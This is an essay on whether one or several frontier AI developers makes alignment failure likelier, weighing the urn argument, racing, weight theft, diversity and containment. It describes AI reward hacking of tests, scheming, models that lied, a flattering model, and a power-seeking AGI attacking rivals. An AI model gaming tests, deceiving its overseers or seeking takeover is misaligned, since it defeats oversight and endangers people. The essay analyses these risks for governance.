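# One AI developer or many: how the number changes the chance and the cost of alignment failure

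## One or many of what: developers, models and running systems

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It is hard because developers shape a modern AI's goals through training instead of programming them directly. A developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers (the weights), trains it on a large amount of text and then on practice tasks, and reinforces whatever behavior scores well. The resulting goals depend on what the scoring rewarded, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

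A handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. People who worry about alignment disagree about whether having several developers is good. Some would prefer a single careful developer with no close competitors. Others would prefer several, even if competition made them rush somewhat, because one developer's mistake would then not be shared by everyone. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because the two camps count different things.

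### What can go wrong

Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it each time the finished program passes a set of tests. The system can earn the reward by writing good software, or by working out what the tests check and writing a program that does little except pass them. If the second route is easier, training will strengthen it. The company then has a misaligned system, meaning an AI whose goals differ in important ways from those its developer intended.

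Mildly misaligned models may already be on the market. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model was very good at pursuing what an automated grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, and the harm in such cases is mostly wasted work. A system with the same kind of fault would be more worrying if it were much more capable and had access to computer networks or to its developer's research.

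An alignment failure occurs when a developer produces a misaligned system and does not catch it before it can act. Both the training and the checking have to go wrong. If the developer's testers catch the fault and retrain the system, the developer loses only some time.

A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, even if that is bad for the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a privately built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) would by default answer to the company's chief executive or governance structure. An intent-aligned system could therefore help its owner do something terrible without any alignment failure. That danger matters a great deal in the wider argument about how many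 developers there should be, but it concerns who holds power and needs to be counted separately from alignment failure.

### How likely, and how bad

The risk from misalignment depends on two factors: the chance that a misaligned system escapes control, and the chance and size of a catastrophe if one does. Changing the number of developers can raise one factor while lowering the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 10% chance of an alignment failure and that the failures are independent (they may well not be, since developers share methods and could share mistakes). The chance of at least one failure is then 10% with one developer and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five. On the first factor alone, five developers look about four times as dangerous as one.

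The second factor is whether a misaligned system can be stopped. If nothing can stop the lone developer's system, every failure is a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If there are five developers, and aligned AIs and the people using them stop a given misaligned system four times out of five, each developer contributes a 2% chance of catastrophe. The five together contribute 1 − 0.98⁵, a little under 10%, which is about the same as for the lone developer. If competition makes everyone hurry and each developer's chance of failure rises from 10% to 15%, the five-developer total rises to 14%. If nobody hurries and the defenders succeed nine times in ten, it falls to 5%.

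These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the defenders are equally strong however many systems have failed. But it shows that neither "more developers means more chances to fail" nor "more developers means more defenders" can settle the matter, because the answer depends on how large each effect is.

### Three counts

The question of how many advanced AIs there are has at least three sensible answers.

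"One or many" can refer to the number of developers, model families or running copies. Developers are the organizations that train frontier models. They usually begin with a long and expensive training stage that produces a base model, then train that base further ("fine-tune" it) into one or more products. Systems with the same base belong to one family. A trained model is a file of weights, and its owner can run copies of that file on as many machines as the owner can afford.

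Product names are a poor guide to the number of developers, models or running systems. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models that four companies had released in 2026 by November 18: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. That is not a count of independent attempts at building an AI, because one underlying model can have two names, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos has fewer of the safeguards that block requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organizations it has verified.

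There are far more running copies than models. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to company figures compiled by the website Globaia. A single job can involve many agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a working operating system.

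Polarity is the number of independent actors that hold the most advanced AI. A world with one such actor is unipolar, and a world with several is multipolar. Writers apply the word to different counts. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems when they ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or several will shape the future. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) counts the organizations running development projects. It is clearer to use developer polarity for the number of organizations building frontier models and system polarity for the number of differently trained AI systems in use. Running more copies of one model increases neither number. The copies start out with the same goals and share any flaw, so 30,000 of them add a great deal of labor but no independent actor.

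The distinction matters for a thought experiment that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use, in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be friendly, so humanity will have some powerful advocates. They tentatively prefer the second situation, but concede that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, and that a high enough chance of such wars would reverse their preference.

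The argument relies on the law of large numbers, which requires many independent draws. A draw here is one attempt to build a new frontier system, which may turn out aligned or misaligned. A thousand copies of one model count as one draw, because at the outset either all of them are aligned or none are. Two companies that fine-tune the same base model have made something between one draw and two, while one company that trains ten models in ten quite different ways might have made nearly ten. The thought experiment therefore supports having differently trained systems, and it supports having many companies only to the extent that this leads to such systems.

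### Four combinations

With two polarities, each of which can be one or several, there are four cases.

| | One kind of system | Several kinds of system |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | A single project trains one frontier model and everyone uses it | A single project trains several models in different ways and sets them to check one another |
| **Several developers** | Many firms compete, all building on one base model | Each firm trains its own models from scratch |

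The top left cell is what most people imagine when they hear of a centralized AI project. The developer has no domestic rival, and everything depends on whether one base model is aligned. The cell also covers an arrangement suggested by Forethought, in which a single project could let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them. Customers would see many brands, and power would be somewhat more spread out, but every product would be built on the same base model.

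At the top right, a lone developer deliberately trains several models on different data or by different methods, keeps them apart, and uses each to look for faults in the others. In theory, this gives both patience and diversity. But the developer must divide its computing power among several training runs or take longer over them, and the same staff, with the same ideas of what a well-behaved system looks like, will have designed all the models. Selling several models is not the same thing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, but companies offer such ranges to suit different budgets, and readers can't tell from the names how much of their training the models have in common.

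The bottom left cell has rivalry without much variety. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports a small instance: the software company Cognition built its coding model SWE-2.1 by further training on a base from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. One product of this sort changes little. If most of the industry worked this way, though, each firm would feel the pressure of competition while a flaw in the common base could reach all of them. How much of such a flaw would survive each firm's own training is an empirical matter. (Whether a firm that only fine-tunes should count as a frontier developer is partly a matter of taste. It counts here so far as it makes its own decisions about safety under pressure from rivals.)

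The bottom right cell is roughly the present. Several developers train their own base models and each watches the others closely.

### Which arguments concern which count

The best-known argument for a single developer is about slack, the time and resources a developer can spend on safety without being overtaken. Forethought argues that when several projects compete, each has a reason to move before the others do, which may be strong enough to make it neglect safety. Racing also makes it harder to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable.

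A developer loses slack when another organization might get there first. A second model family inside the same company takes away little or none, although teams within one project can race each other too. Slack therefore depends on developer polarity. Merging five companies into one would create some slack even if the merged company went on to train five kinds of system, but how much is less clear. Forethought points out that regulation could calm a race between several Western projects, that customers and critics sometimes reward the safer competitor, and that a merged Western project would still face China.

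The arguments from diversity and containment concern the number of different systems, not the number of developers. Diversity is the hope that a flaw in one way of training will be absent from systems trained another way. Containment is the hope that aligned systems, and the people using them, can stop a misaligned one. Both require systems that differ, but neither requires any particular owner. It takes a further argument to get from the dangers of racing to the conclusion that there should be one model, or from the 10% thought experiment to the conclusion that there should be many companies.

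The two counts tend to move together. Separate companies produce separate systems without anybody planning it, whereas a lone developer would have to choose variety and keep funding it. Forethought notes a similar weakness in the checks that a single project might place on its own power, which would be easier to abandon because they would be matters of policy rather than competitive survival. A lone developer seems likely to abandon its fourth and fifth model families just as easily when money gets tight. Having several organizations also helps in its own right, because a competitor has a motive to examine a rival's system and publicize its faults, and a sister team may lack that motive.

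### The frontier in late 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary (it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In early August 2026 Anthropic's best model stood at 162.5 and OpenAI's at 161.7, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at that pace and well inside the margin of error. Moonshot followed at 157.3 and Alibaba at 156.4, with Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI all around 154. By November 26 Anthropic and OpenAI were level at 174, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who called the frontier a two-horse race. Google has a claim to be a third contender. It released its Gemini 4 series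 in the autumn, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Every model to hold Epoch's top score since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or retrain, four months behind the best closed models on average since January. Epoch warns that the true gap could be wider, because there is some evidence that makers of open models tune them harder to the benchmarks.

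So there are two or three developers at the very front, and perhaps half a dozen more within a year of them. Leads this short bear on whether several developers would end up as several surviving systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the worst case, in which the first power-seeking AGI tries to disable every potential rival. It succeeds if its attack time is shorter than the second AGI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defense:

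attack time < lag + defense time

In one of their illustrations, the attack takes about 30 units of time, the defense takes 3 and the lag is 15, and a single system has about a 0.3% chance of prevailing. In another, the attack takes 6, the defense still takes 3 and the lag is 60, and a single system almost certainly prevails. With a lag of three weeks, an attack that took months to prepare would probably come too late, while one that took days would succeed whatever the defender did. Benchmark scores for released models are also poor evidence of what a developer holds back, and a lead of a few weeks matters more the faster capabilities improve.

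## The case for one careful developer

The simplest case for a single developer is that each new advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so humanity should take that risk as seldom as possible. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, made this case in comments on the web forum LessWrong, where he posts in a personal capacity. He was replying to a Forethought note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on whether the West should have just one AGI project. They had tentatively concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Scher thought they had left out an important argument.

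### Drawing from an urn

Scher compares possible AGIs to balls in an urn, some aligned and some misaligned. Building an AGI means drawing a ball. The image comes from Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the suggestion that if people keep inventing things, they may eventually invent something that destroys humanity by default. The share of misaligned balls depends partly on how good alignment research is. People disagree about that share, but the argument requires only that it be large enough to worry about.

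Scher then claims that a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, because he expects attack to be easier than defense. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, gives the example of a biological weapon developed in secret and released all at once. If one developer builds an aligned AGI and another builds a misaligned one three months later, Scher thinks the head start would help little. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because if early aligned systems could reliably stop later misaligned ones, an additional developer might build the system that protects everyone.

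If the claim is right, people can lower the risk by improving the mix of balls and by drawing fewer of them. Scher would like a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned AI for alignment research to improve the mix, and draw again only when they are confident of the result.

Waiting between attempts to build an AI system can matter as much as limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system. If five developers each make one attempt at about the same time, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system is about 23%. If one developer makes five attempts in succession, and learns enough from each success to halve the risk of the next attempt, the chance is about 9%. The halving is an invented figure, and a developer in a hurry would learn less.

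Having more developers means that more new systems are trained, each of which could be misaligned. This is true even if nobody races, because each developer runs its own program and nobody can stop them all. Racing increases the risk further because developers cut corners, which makes each system more likely to be misaligned, and train new systems more often for fear of losing. But a lone developer that trained new systems as often as five rivals do would give up much of the benefit. The argument therefore supports training few systems, and having a single developer is one way to do that.

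Scher seems to accept this. He says he would also call it centralization if regulators decided who could train which models, when, and by what methods. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only when a single project trains all the base models. Scher would therefore call five companies under one strict licensing body centralized, while Davidson and Hadshar would call them decentralized, so this part of their disagreement is about the definition of "centralization".

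### The unilateralist's curse

The urn argument resembles another argument against having many independent actors. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and who could each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, most may see this and hold back, but it will still happen if just one person misjudges it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

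In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents sees V plus a random error. An agent acts if the value it sees is positive. When V is negative, each agent has some probability p of acting by mistake, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one acts wrongly about half the time. The harm arises because the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent favors it, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased.

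The same formula gives the chance of at least one bad ball in several independent draws, but Scher points out that the randomness has a different source. In the unilateralist's curse, the action has the same value whoever takes it, and the agents differ in how they judge it. In the urn argument, the developers may all judge the risk correctly. If five developers agree that a new system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and each accepts that risk, they still run it five times. Scher wants to "incur e.g., a 5% misalignment risk as few times as we have to."

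The remedies therefore also differ. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share what they know, or that each require a more favorable estimate before acting alone. In one version of their model, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 when there are two agents and 1 when there are four. These measures could restrain an overconfident developer, but they would not help against a risk that everyone had estimated correctly and chosen to take.

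With several developers, a dangerous training run would probably be more likely to start, and a pause would be harder to keep. The developer least worried about the run would be the first to start it. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a mirror image of this problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. In the mirror image, any one member of a group can block something that needs everybody, such as a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. Similarly, any one of several rival developers can end a pause by carrying on, whereas a lone developer can pause by making one decision.

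### Time and concentrated effort

A lone developer should also have more slack, for the reasons in the previous section, although it might not use that slack for safety. It could also put all its safety effort into one design. Five developers with five designs need five sets of tests, and what one learns about its system may not apply to the others. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, list the "centralized ability to implement safeguards" among the advantages of a single US government project. This seems plausible, but they do not estimate how much safer it would make a system. Relying on one design also creates a monoculture, in which one flaw affects everything.

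Davidson and Hadshar think customers might reward the safer of several competitors, but Scher doubts the effect would be large. He compares it to the small change in buying habits when companies advertise their environmental and social record, and says that hardly any customers cared when OpenAI lost its safety team. He also guesses that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check a technical argument that one family of AIs is aligned and another is not. A reply in the same discussion points out that customers benefit personally from an aligned AI, unlike from a supplier's environmental record, and that they could rely on the judgment of a regulator or a government institute. The reply works best for faults that customers can notice, because a system that behaved well in everyday use and badly only when the stakes were high would give them no reason to switch.

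### One set of weights to guard

With fewer AI projects, there are fewer places to steal a frontier model's weights from. A thief gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it and can train the model further. The theft therefore creates another developer, perhaps a careless one, and shortens the victim's lead.

Scher illustrates this with figures that he says he made up. Suppose that attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single centralized project. If there are three projects instead, the attackers have to divide their efforts, so their chance against each might fall to 33%. But they need to succeed only once, and the chance that they rob at least one project is

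1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Three projects would be as safe as one only if dividing the attackers' efforts cut their chance of success against each project to about 21%. Uneven security slightly raises the chance that they succeed against at least one. If their chances against the three projects were 10%, 33% and 56%, which have the same average, that overall chance would be about 73%. Scher expects security to be uneven because some companies care about it less than others, and he expects a government project to care at least as much as the average company.

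The calculation also assumes the three attempts are independent. If all three projects relied on the same software and one flaw exposed them all to theft, the chance of any theft could be as low as 33%, below the 50% for a single project. The calculation also treats every theft as equally bad, which is true only if the projects have similar capabilities, and Scher admits this is a poor assumption.

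Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but think other countries would try harder and might start earlier. If this raised the attackers' chance of success against the single project from 50% to 70%, that project would lose its advantage in Scher's example. A merged project could also grow so large that it had more people and buildings to protect than the projects it replaced. In an example from the discussion, one project of 1,000 people replaces three laboratories of 100 each. Having one set of weights is therefore probably an advantage, but a smaller one than the difference between 50% and 70% suggests.

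### An international monopoly

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favors a single project run by a coalition of democratic countries. His model is Intelsat, an organization that several governments set up to run communications satellites. He thinks this project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly on AGI, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. He particularly wants the project to be able to slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly improve AI. He thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

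The monopoly would depend on member countries banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) outside the project, unless the project approved them and inspectors could verify that the resulting AI could not automate much of AI research. To get decisively ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control, including the ability to stop and start. In Scher's terms, he would draw the first ball earlier so that he could wait longer before the next, which helps only if the project does wait.

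Founding members other than the United States would have some say over how careful the project was. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but deploying a model or changing the goals that developers train into it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The proposal's examples of major decisions don't include starting or pausing a training run, although a safety policy that itself needed a two-thirds vote would govern development. This could be a gap, since a misaligned system might act before anyone deploys it. The project could also hire more than one company to do the work, which would make it a monopoly with several developers inside it.

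MacAskill is not confident in the plan. He worries about how unusual it would be, concentration of power, bureaucracy, and bad decisions. When he compares the project with one run by the US government alone, he lists incompetence leading to an AI takeover among the possible disadvantages.

### Why MIRI prefers a halt

Someone who takes the urn argument seriously and thinks most of the balls are bad would not want even one developer to draw. This is roughly MIRI's position. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures for their risk of loss of control, meaning AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of its own goals. They rate a US national project "High", the same as a world of lightly regulated companies. A world in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage gets "Mid", and a global halt gets "Low". These ratings are their own judgments, but they show that people can worry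 a great deal about misalignment and still expect little benefit from merging companies. Barnett and Scher list an arms race among the national project's drawbacks and think nobody yet has a reliable way to control superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and monitored those above 10²² FLOP. The halt could last for decades. The plan includes a single, globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt, along with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues would want most alignment research done before such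 a project began, whereas MacAskill would set up the project to gain time for that research.

### A careful developer with no rivals

The case for one developer assumes that the developer is careful. In the previous section's example, a single developer could be about four times as likely to fail as each of five rivals before the chance of at least one failure was higher than with the group. But a reckless project could be that bad, and no other developer would have a more careful system in reserve. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note expected that if the US government launched a project soon, it would put someone in charge who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Davidson and Hadshar think that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than whether there is one project or several. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how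 a national project could recognize that its own strategy had become too dangerous.

The case also depends on there being no serious rival outside the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Creating a single project could also provoke rivals. Forethought warns that if other countries expect the first AGI project to end up governing the world, they will be more likely to steal its weights, take shortcuts on safety, or attack it. MacAskill would therefore offer cooperative outsiders a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models.

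Keeping rivals out would also become harder with time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. A monopoly that relied on watching large data centers would have to watch smaller and smaller ones, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into AI algorithms.

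## The case for several developers

More developers means more chances to build a misaligned system, but also more chances to learn how to build an aligned one. Hadshar made this point in reply to Scher's urn argument, and said it was not obvious to her that a second or third draw would make things worse overall. Her co-author Davidson went further and thought it was also plausible that one aligned system could save the outcome ("one good apple saves the bunch"), whereas Scher had in effect argued that one misaligned system would ruin it.

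### What one good developer could do

Davidson named three ways a single responsible developer could change everyone's prospects. It could find an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, and share it. It could run convincing experiments showing that standard training produces AIs that seek power against their makers' wishes. Or it could work out safety practices that a company can follow while still making money, which would make it hard for competitors to claim that safety was unaffordable.

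In late 2024, he thought there was almost no empirical evidence that power-seeking arises by default, let alone scheming (an AI hiding its real goals from the people who test it). If one developer found strong evidence in its experiments, he expected engineers, executives, regulators and open-source projects to change their attitudes, and every project to look much harder for scheming. Researchers could also vary the training to learn what causes scheming. He thought all this would be less likely if someone picked one of the top five companies at random and closed the other four. That seems right, since the remaining company might never look for it. But Scher wants a careful developer, which would be better than one picked at random.

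If a government used the evidence to restrain other companies, Scher would count that as centralization in his broad sense. If the evidence only persuaded the leading companies, he thought this might gain one to three years before open-source developers and others reached the same level. He also doubted that a company would share a valuable alignment method with its competitors. Many developers had published responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they intend to have before building more capable systems. Scher saw some pressure to publish such a policy but little to publish a good one, and he counted Meta and xAI among the developers that had none at the time.

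Scher roughly estimated that a shared alignment method would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for shared experimental evidence and 20% for shared safety practices. So he and Davidson agree that a shared method would probably help a great deal, and disagree mainly about whether anyone would share it. After Davidson's reply, Scher was more optimistic about the experimental evidence, although he still expected the results to be murky and people to argue over what they meant.

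Davidson had two answers to the worry about secrecy. First, a company that kept its method to itself could still use its aligned AGI to gather evidence about whether other companies' AIs were aligned. Second, he suspected that alignment needed no fundamental breakthrough, and that a very competent project with the right priorities and good processes could probably use AI systems to solve it safely. If so, competitors could copy some of what the project did without learning any trade secrets, though good judgment is also hard to copy.

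### Two successes in five

Davidson guessed that humanity would have better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the five projects are certain to include two aligned systems along with three misaligned ones, while the single project has a three-in-five chance of producing no aligned system at all.

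Whether the group is safer depends on what the two successful projects can do about the other three. Suppose that nobody could stop the lone project's system if it were misaligned, so that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. In the group, suppose that the aligned systems and the people using them stop each misaligned system with probability c, and that these outcomes are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then

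1 − c³

The chance of catastrophe is 60% when c is about 74%. If the defenders are better than that, the five projects are safer than the one. At c = 90% the chance falls to 27%, and at c = 50% it rises to 88%. If a defense works either against all three systems or against none, the defenders need to succeed only 40% of the time for the five projects to be as safe as the one.

The successful projects might also help or persuade the others to fix their systems before those systems do any harm. If the chance of this is s, the chance of catastrophe becomes

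(1 − s)(1 − c³)

When s is above 40%, the five projects are safer than the one even if nobody can ever stop a misaligned system. Davidson's argument can therefore hold despite Scher's main objection, that attack is easier than defense, if good developers can influence the others early enough. None of Davidson's three examples involves an aligned AI fighting a misaligned one.

The comparison slightly overstates the group's advantage, because five projects that each have a 40% chance of success will produce two successes on average, but not every time. This hardly matters if their results are independent, since at least one project then succeeds about 92% of the time. Even if we count every world without an aligned system as lost, the required value of c stays at about 73%. But linked results would make a great deal of difference. Alignment might be easy enough for all five projects or too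 hard for any of them, in which case the group has the same 40% chance of producing an aligned system as the lone project.

Davidson also did not count the lone project's extra time as an advantage. If that time raised its chance of solving alignment from 40% to 60%, and the successful projects in the group could not help the others, the defenders would need to stop each misaligned system about 84% of the time for the group to be as safe. So having several developers is safer if their results differ and the successful ones can either spread their methods or defend the world fairly reliably. Otherwise, a single developer can easily be safer.

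### Races to the top

Competition might push some developers to be safer. According to Forethought, competing projects have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

A merger would leave fewer outsiders to do this scrutiny. Forethought makes this point about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI serve its developer or some small group. Such a bias would be a deliberate abuse, not an alignment failure, but outsiders with the right skills could look for accidental faults too. Forethought concedes that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

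A company that publishes safety research to look good has less reason to publish what would help its competitors most. Scher thought roughly this had happened by late 2024. He had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. Most of the published research was not closely related to products, such as studies of models' internal workings or of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Work of that kind could still produce the experiments that Davidson hoped for, which weakens this evidence.

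Scher's doubts about customers grew after OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in 2025. In a later exchange under Davidson and Hadshar's note, he observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including him, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. He now thought it somewhat more likely that companies would deploy misaligned AIs and that customers would complain but keep using them. But OpenAI had also withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much, and Scher expected companies to make some progress on lying, at least where customers ran into it every day.

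Davidson agreed that this counted against his hopes for customer pressure, but only a little, since he did not expect a typical government-led project to do much better. He thought a well-designed one, led by responsible people, could do far better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

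The episode shows that customers will put up with a dishonest model if it is useful enough. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed a model might one day rob them. Another participant in the discussion suggested that customers might start to care if developers caught scheming AIs carrying out well-made plans in the laboratory. Customer pressure would then depend on somebody first finding and publishing the evidence.

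Davidson and Hadshar guess that merging the Western projects would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, partly because of races to the top. They also expect a merger to intensify the race with China, and they count on regulation to calm the race among Western companies, though they admit that good regulation is hard, especially in such a new field. They put the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a merger.

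### A misaligned system with no equals

Hadshar's other reply to Scher was about how bad a failure would be. Hadshar worried more about a misaligned system with no equals than about one, or even several, in a world that also contained powerful aligned systems. In the second case, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, humanity would have some powerful allies, and people too weak to defeat a superintelligence by themselves might still determine which of two superintelligences won.

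Scher expects superintelligent AIs in such a world to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, and thinks the aligned ones would fail to defend against at least one of the resulting lethal technologies. This is a serious objection to the idea that aligned rivals would make the world safe, but it does not show that a misaligned system would be as dangerous with rivals as without them.

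*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds research into decentralized AI, makes a more general argument about single points of failure. If the most advanced AI is all in one place, an accident there can be catastrophic, and the place becomes a very tempting target for attackers and extortionists. The essay grants that a world with many powerful AIs would also be dangerous, with continual attempts at takeover and the spread of biological and cyber weapons. It claims only that such a world deserves more attention and might be the lesser evil.

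One of its examples is seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system. It gives each component access only to the memory and other resources that the component needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part does not gain control of the rest. Systems built on it withstood a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The example supports separating parts that might fail, but having five AI developers does not by itself separate their systems, which may all use the same internet and cloud computers. The components also all rely on seL4 itself. This single point of failure is acceptable because seL4's designers have a mathematical proof that it keeps the components apart. Nobody has a comparable proof for a frontier model, so the same argument does not justify relying on a lone developer.

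The essay also argues that one organization would spend less than a whole industry on red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The industry's larger total is not obviously better if it has more systems to test. The essay's stronger point is that the public often finds problems that a developer's own testers missed. A lone developer could also let the public use its system, but would have less reason to. Forethought notes that a project without competitors would face no pressure to sell its most advanced models.

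A lone project might also commit to the wrong approach. In the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one commenter gave nuclear fusion as an example. On this account, fusion research included many projects in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the tokamak, argued for a single very large machine and won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another participant estimated that about half of this century's fusion companies use other designs. Others replied that the real obstacles had been poor magnets, materials and electronics, and that fusion became centralized because it was hard. The history is too disputed to be strong evidence. Even if the critics of centralization are right about fusion, a project that neglected good ideas might make slower progress on AI capabilities as well as safety, and Davidson acknowledged that slower progress could leave more time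 for alignment.

### Mistakes that people can see and survive

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering advanced because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He wants a large, open research effort at the AI frontier, and thinks access to the frontier should not be limited to people inside a handful of private companies.

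Aviation is a helpful example because its mistakes are unusually easy to learn from. Manufacturers build different aircraft, so a faulty part in one model doesn't necessarily affect the others. A crash is hard to miss, investigators can often find the cause, and the rest of the industry survives even a terrible crash and can learn from it.

The case for several developers depends on some of them avoiding the failures of others, and on people noticing failures in time to correct them. If all the developers use the same flawed training method, all their systems may be misaligned. If a misaligned system behaves well until it is powerful enough to act, competitors, customers and regulators may find nothing to correct. Experiments on weaker systems could still give a warning if those systems fail in the same way.

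Failures must also be small enough to survive, and Davidson doubted that they always would be. He thought the benefits of one good developer would far outweigh the harm from a bad one at the capabilities of late 2024 and for the next few years. But he thought this could easily reverse once superhuman AIs could design weapons capable of ending the world. A good developer would therefore have to spread its methods or evidence before then, while other developers could still correct their mistakes.

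## Positions in between: a few developers, a shared training body, or no preference

Davidson, who argued that one good developer might rescue the rest, thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. He and Hadshar have also suggested that a central body could control one part of AI development while competing companies do the rest. Some people think the number of developers matters much less than how well they run their projects, or than whether anyone can align a superintelligence at all.

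### Two, but not six

Davidson did not explain the numbers. One possible explanation is that a second developer provides the first outside check on either developer's system, but also adds one more chance for alignment to fail.

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system that its own tests miss, and a rival has a 50% chance of noticing the fault early enough for someone to fix it. A lone developer has no rival, so the expected number of uncaught failures is 0.1. With two developers, the expected number of faults missed by their own tests doubles to 0.2, but rivals catch half of them, which leaves 0.1 uncaught. A second developer therefore reduces the expected number of uncaught failures if rivals catch more than half of each other's missed faults, and increases it if they catch fewer.

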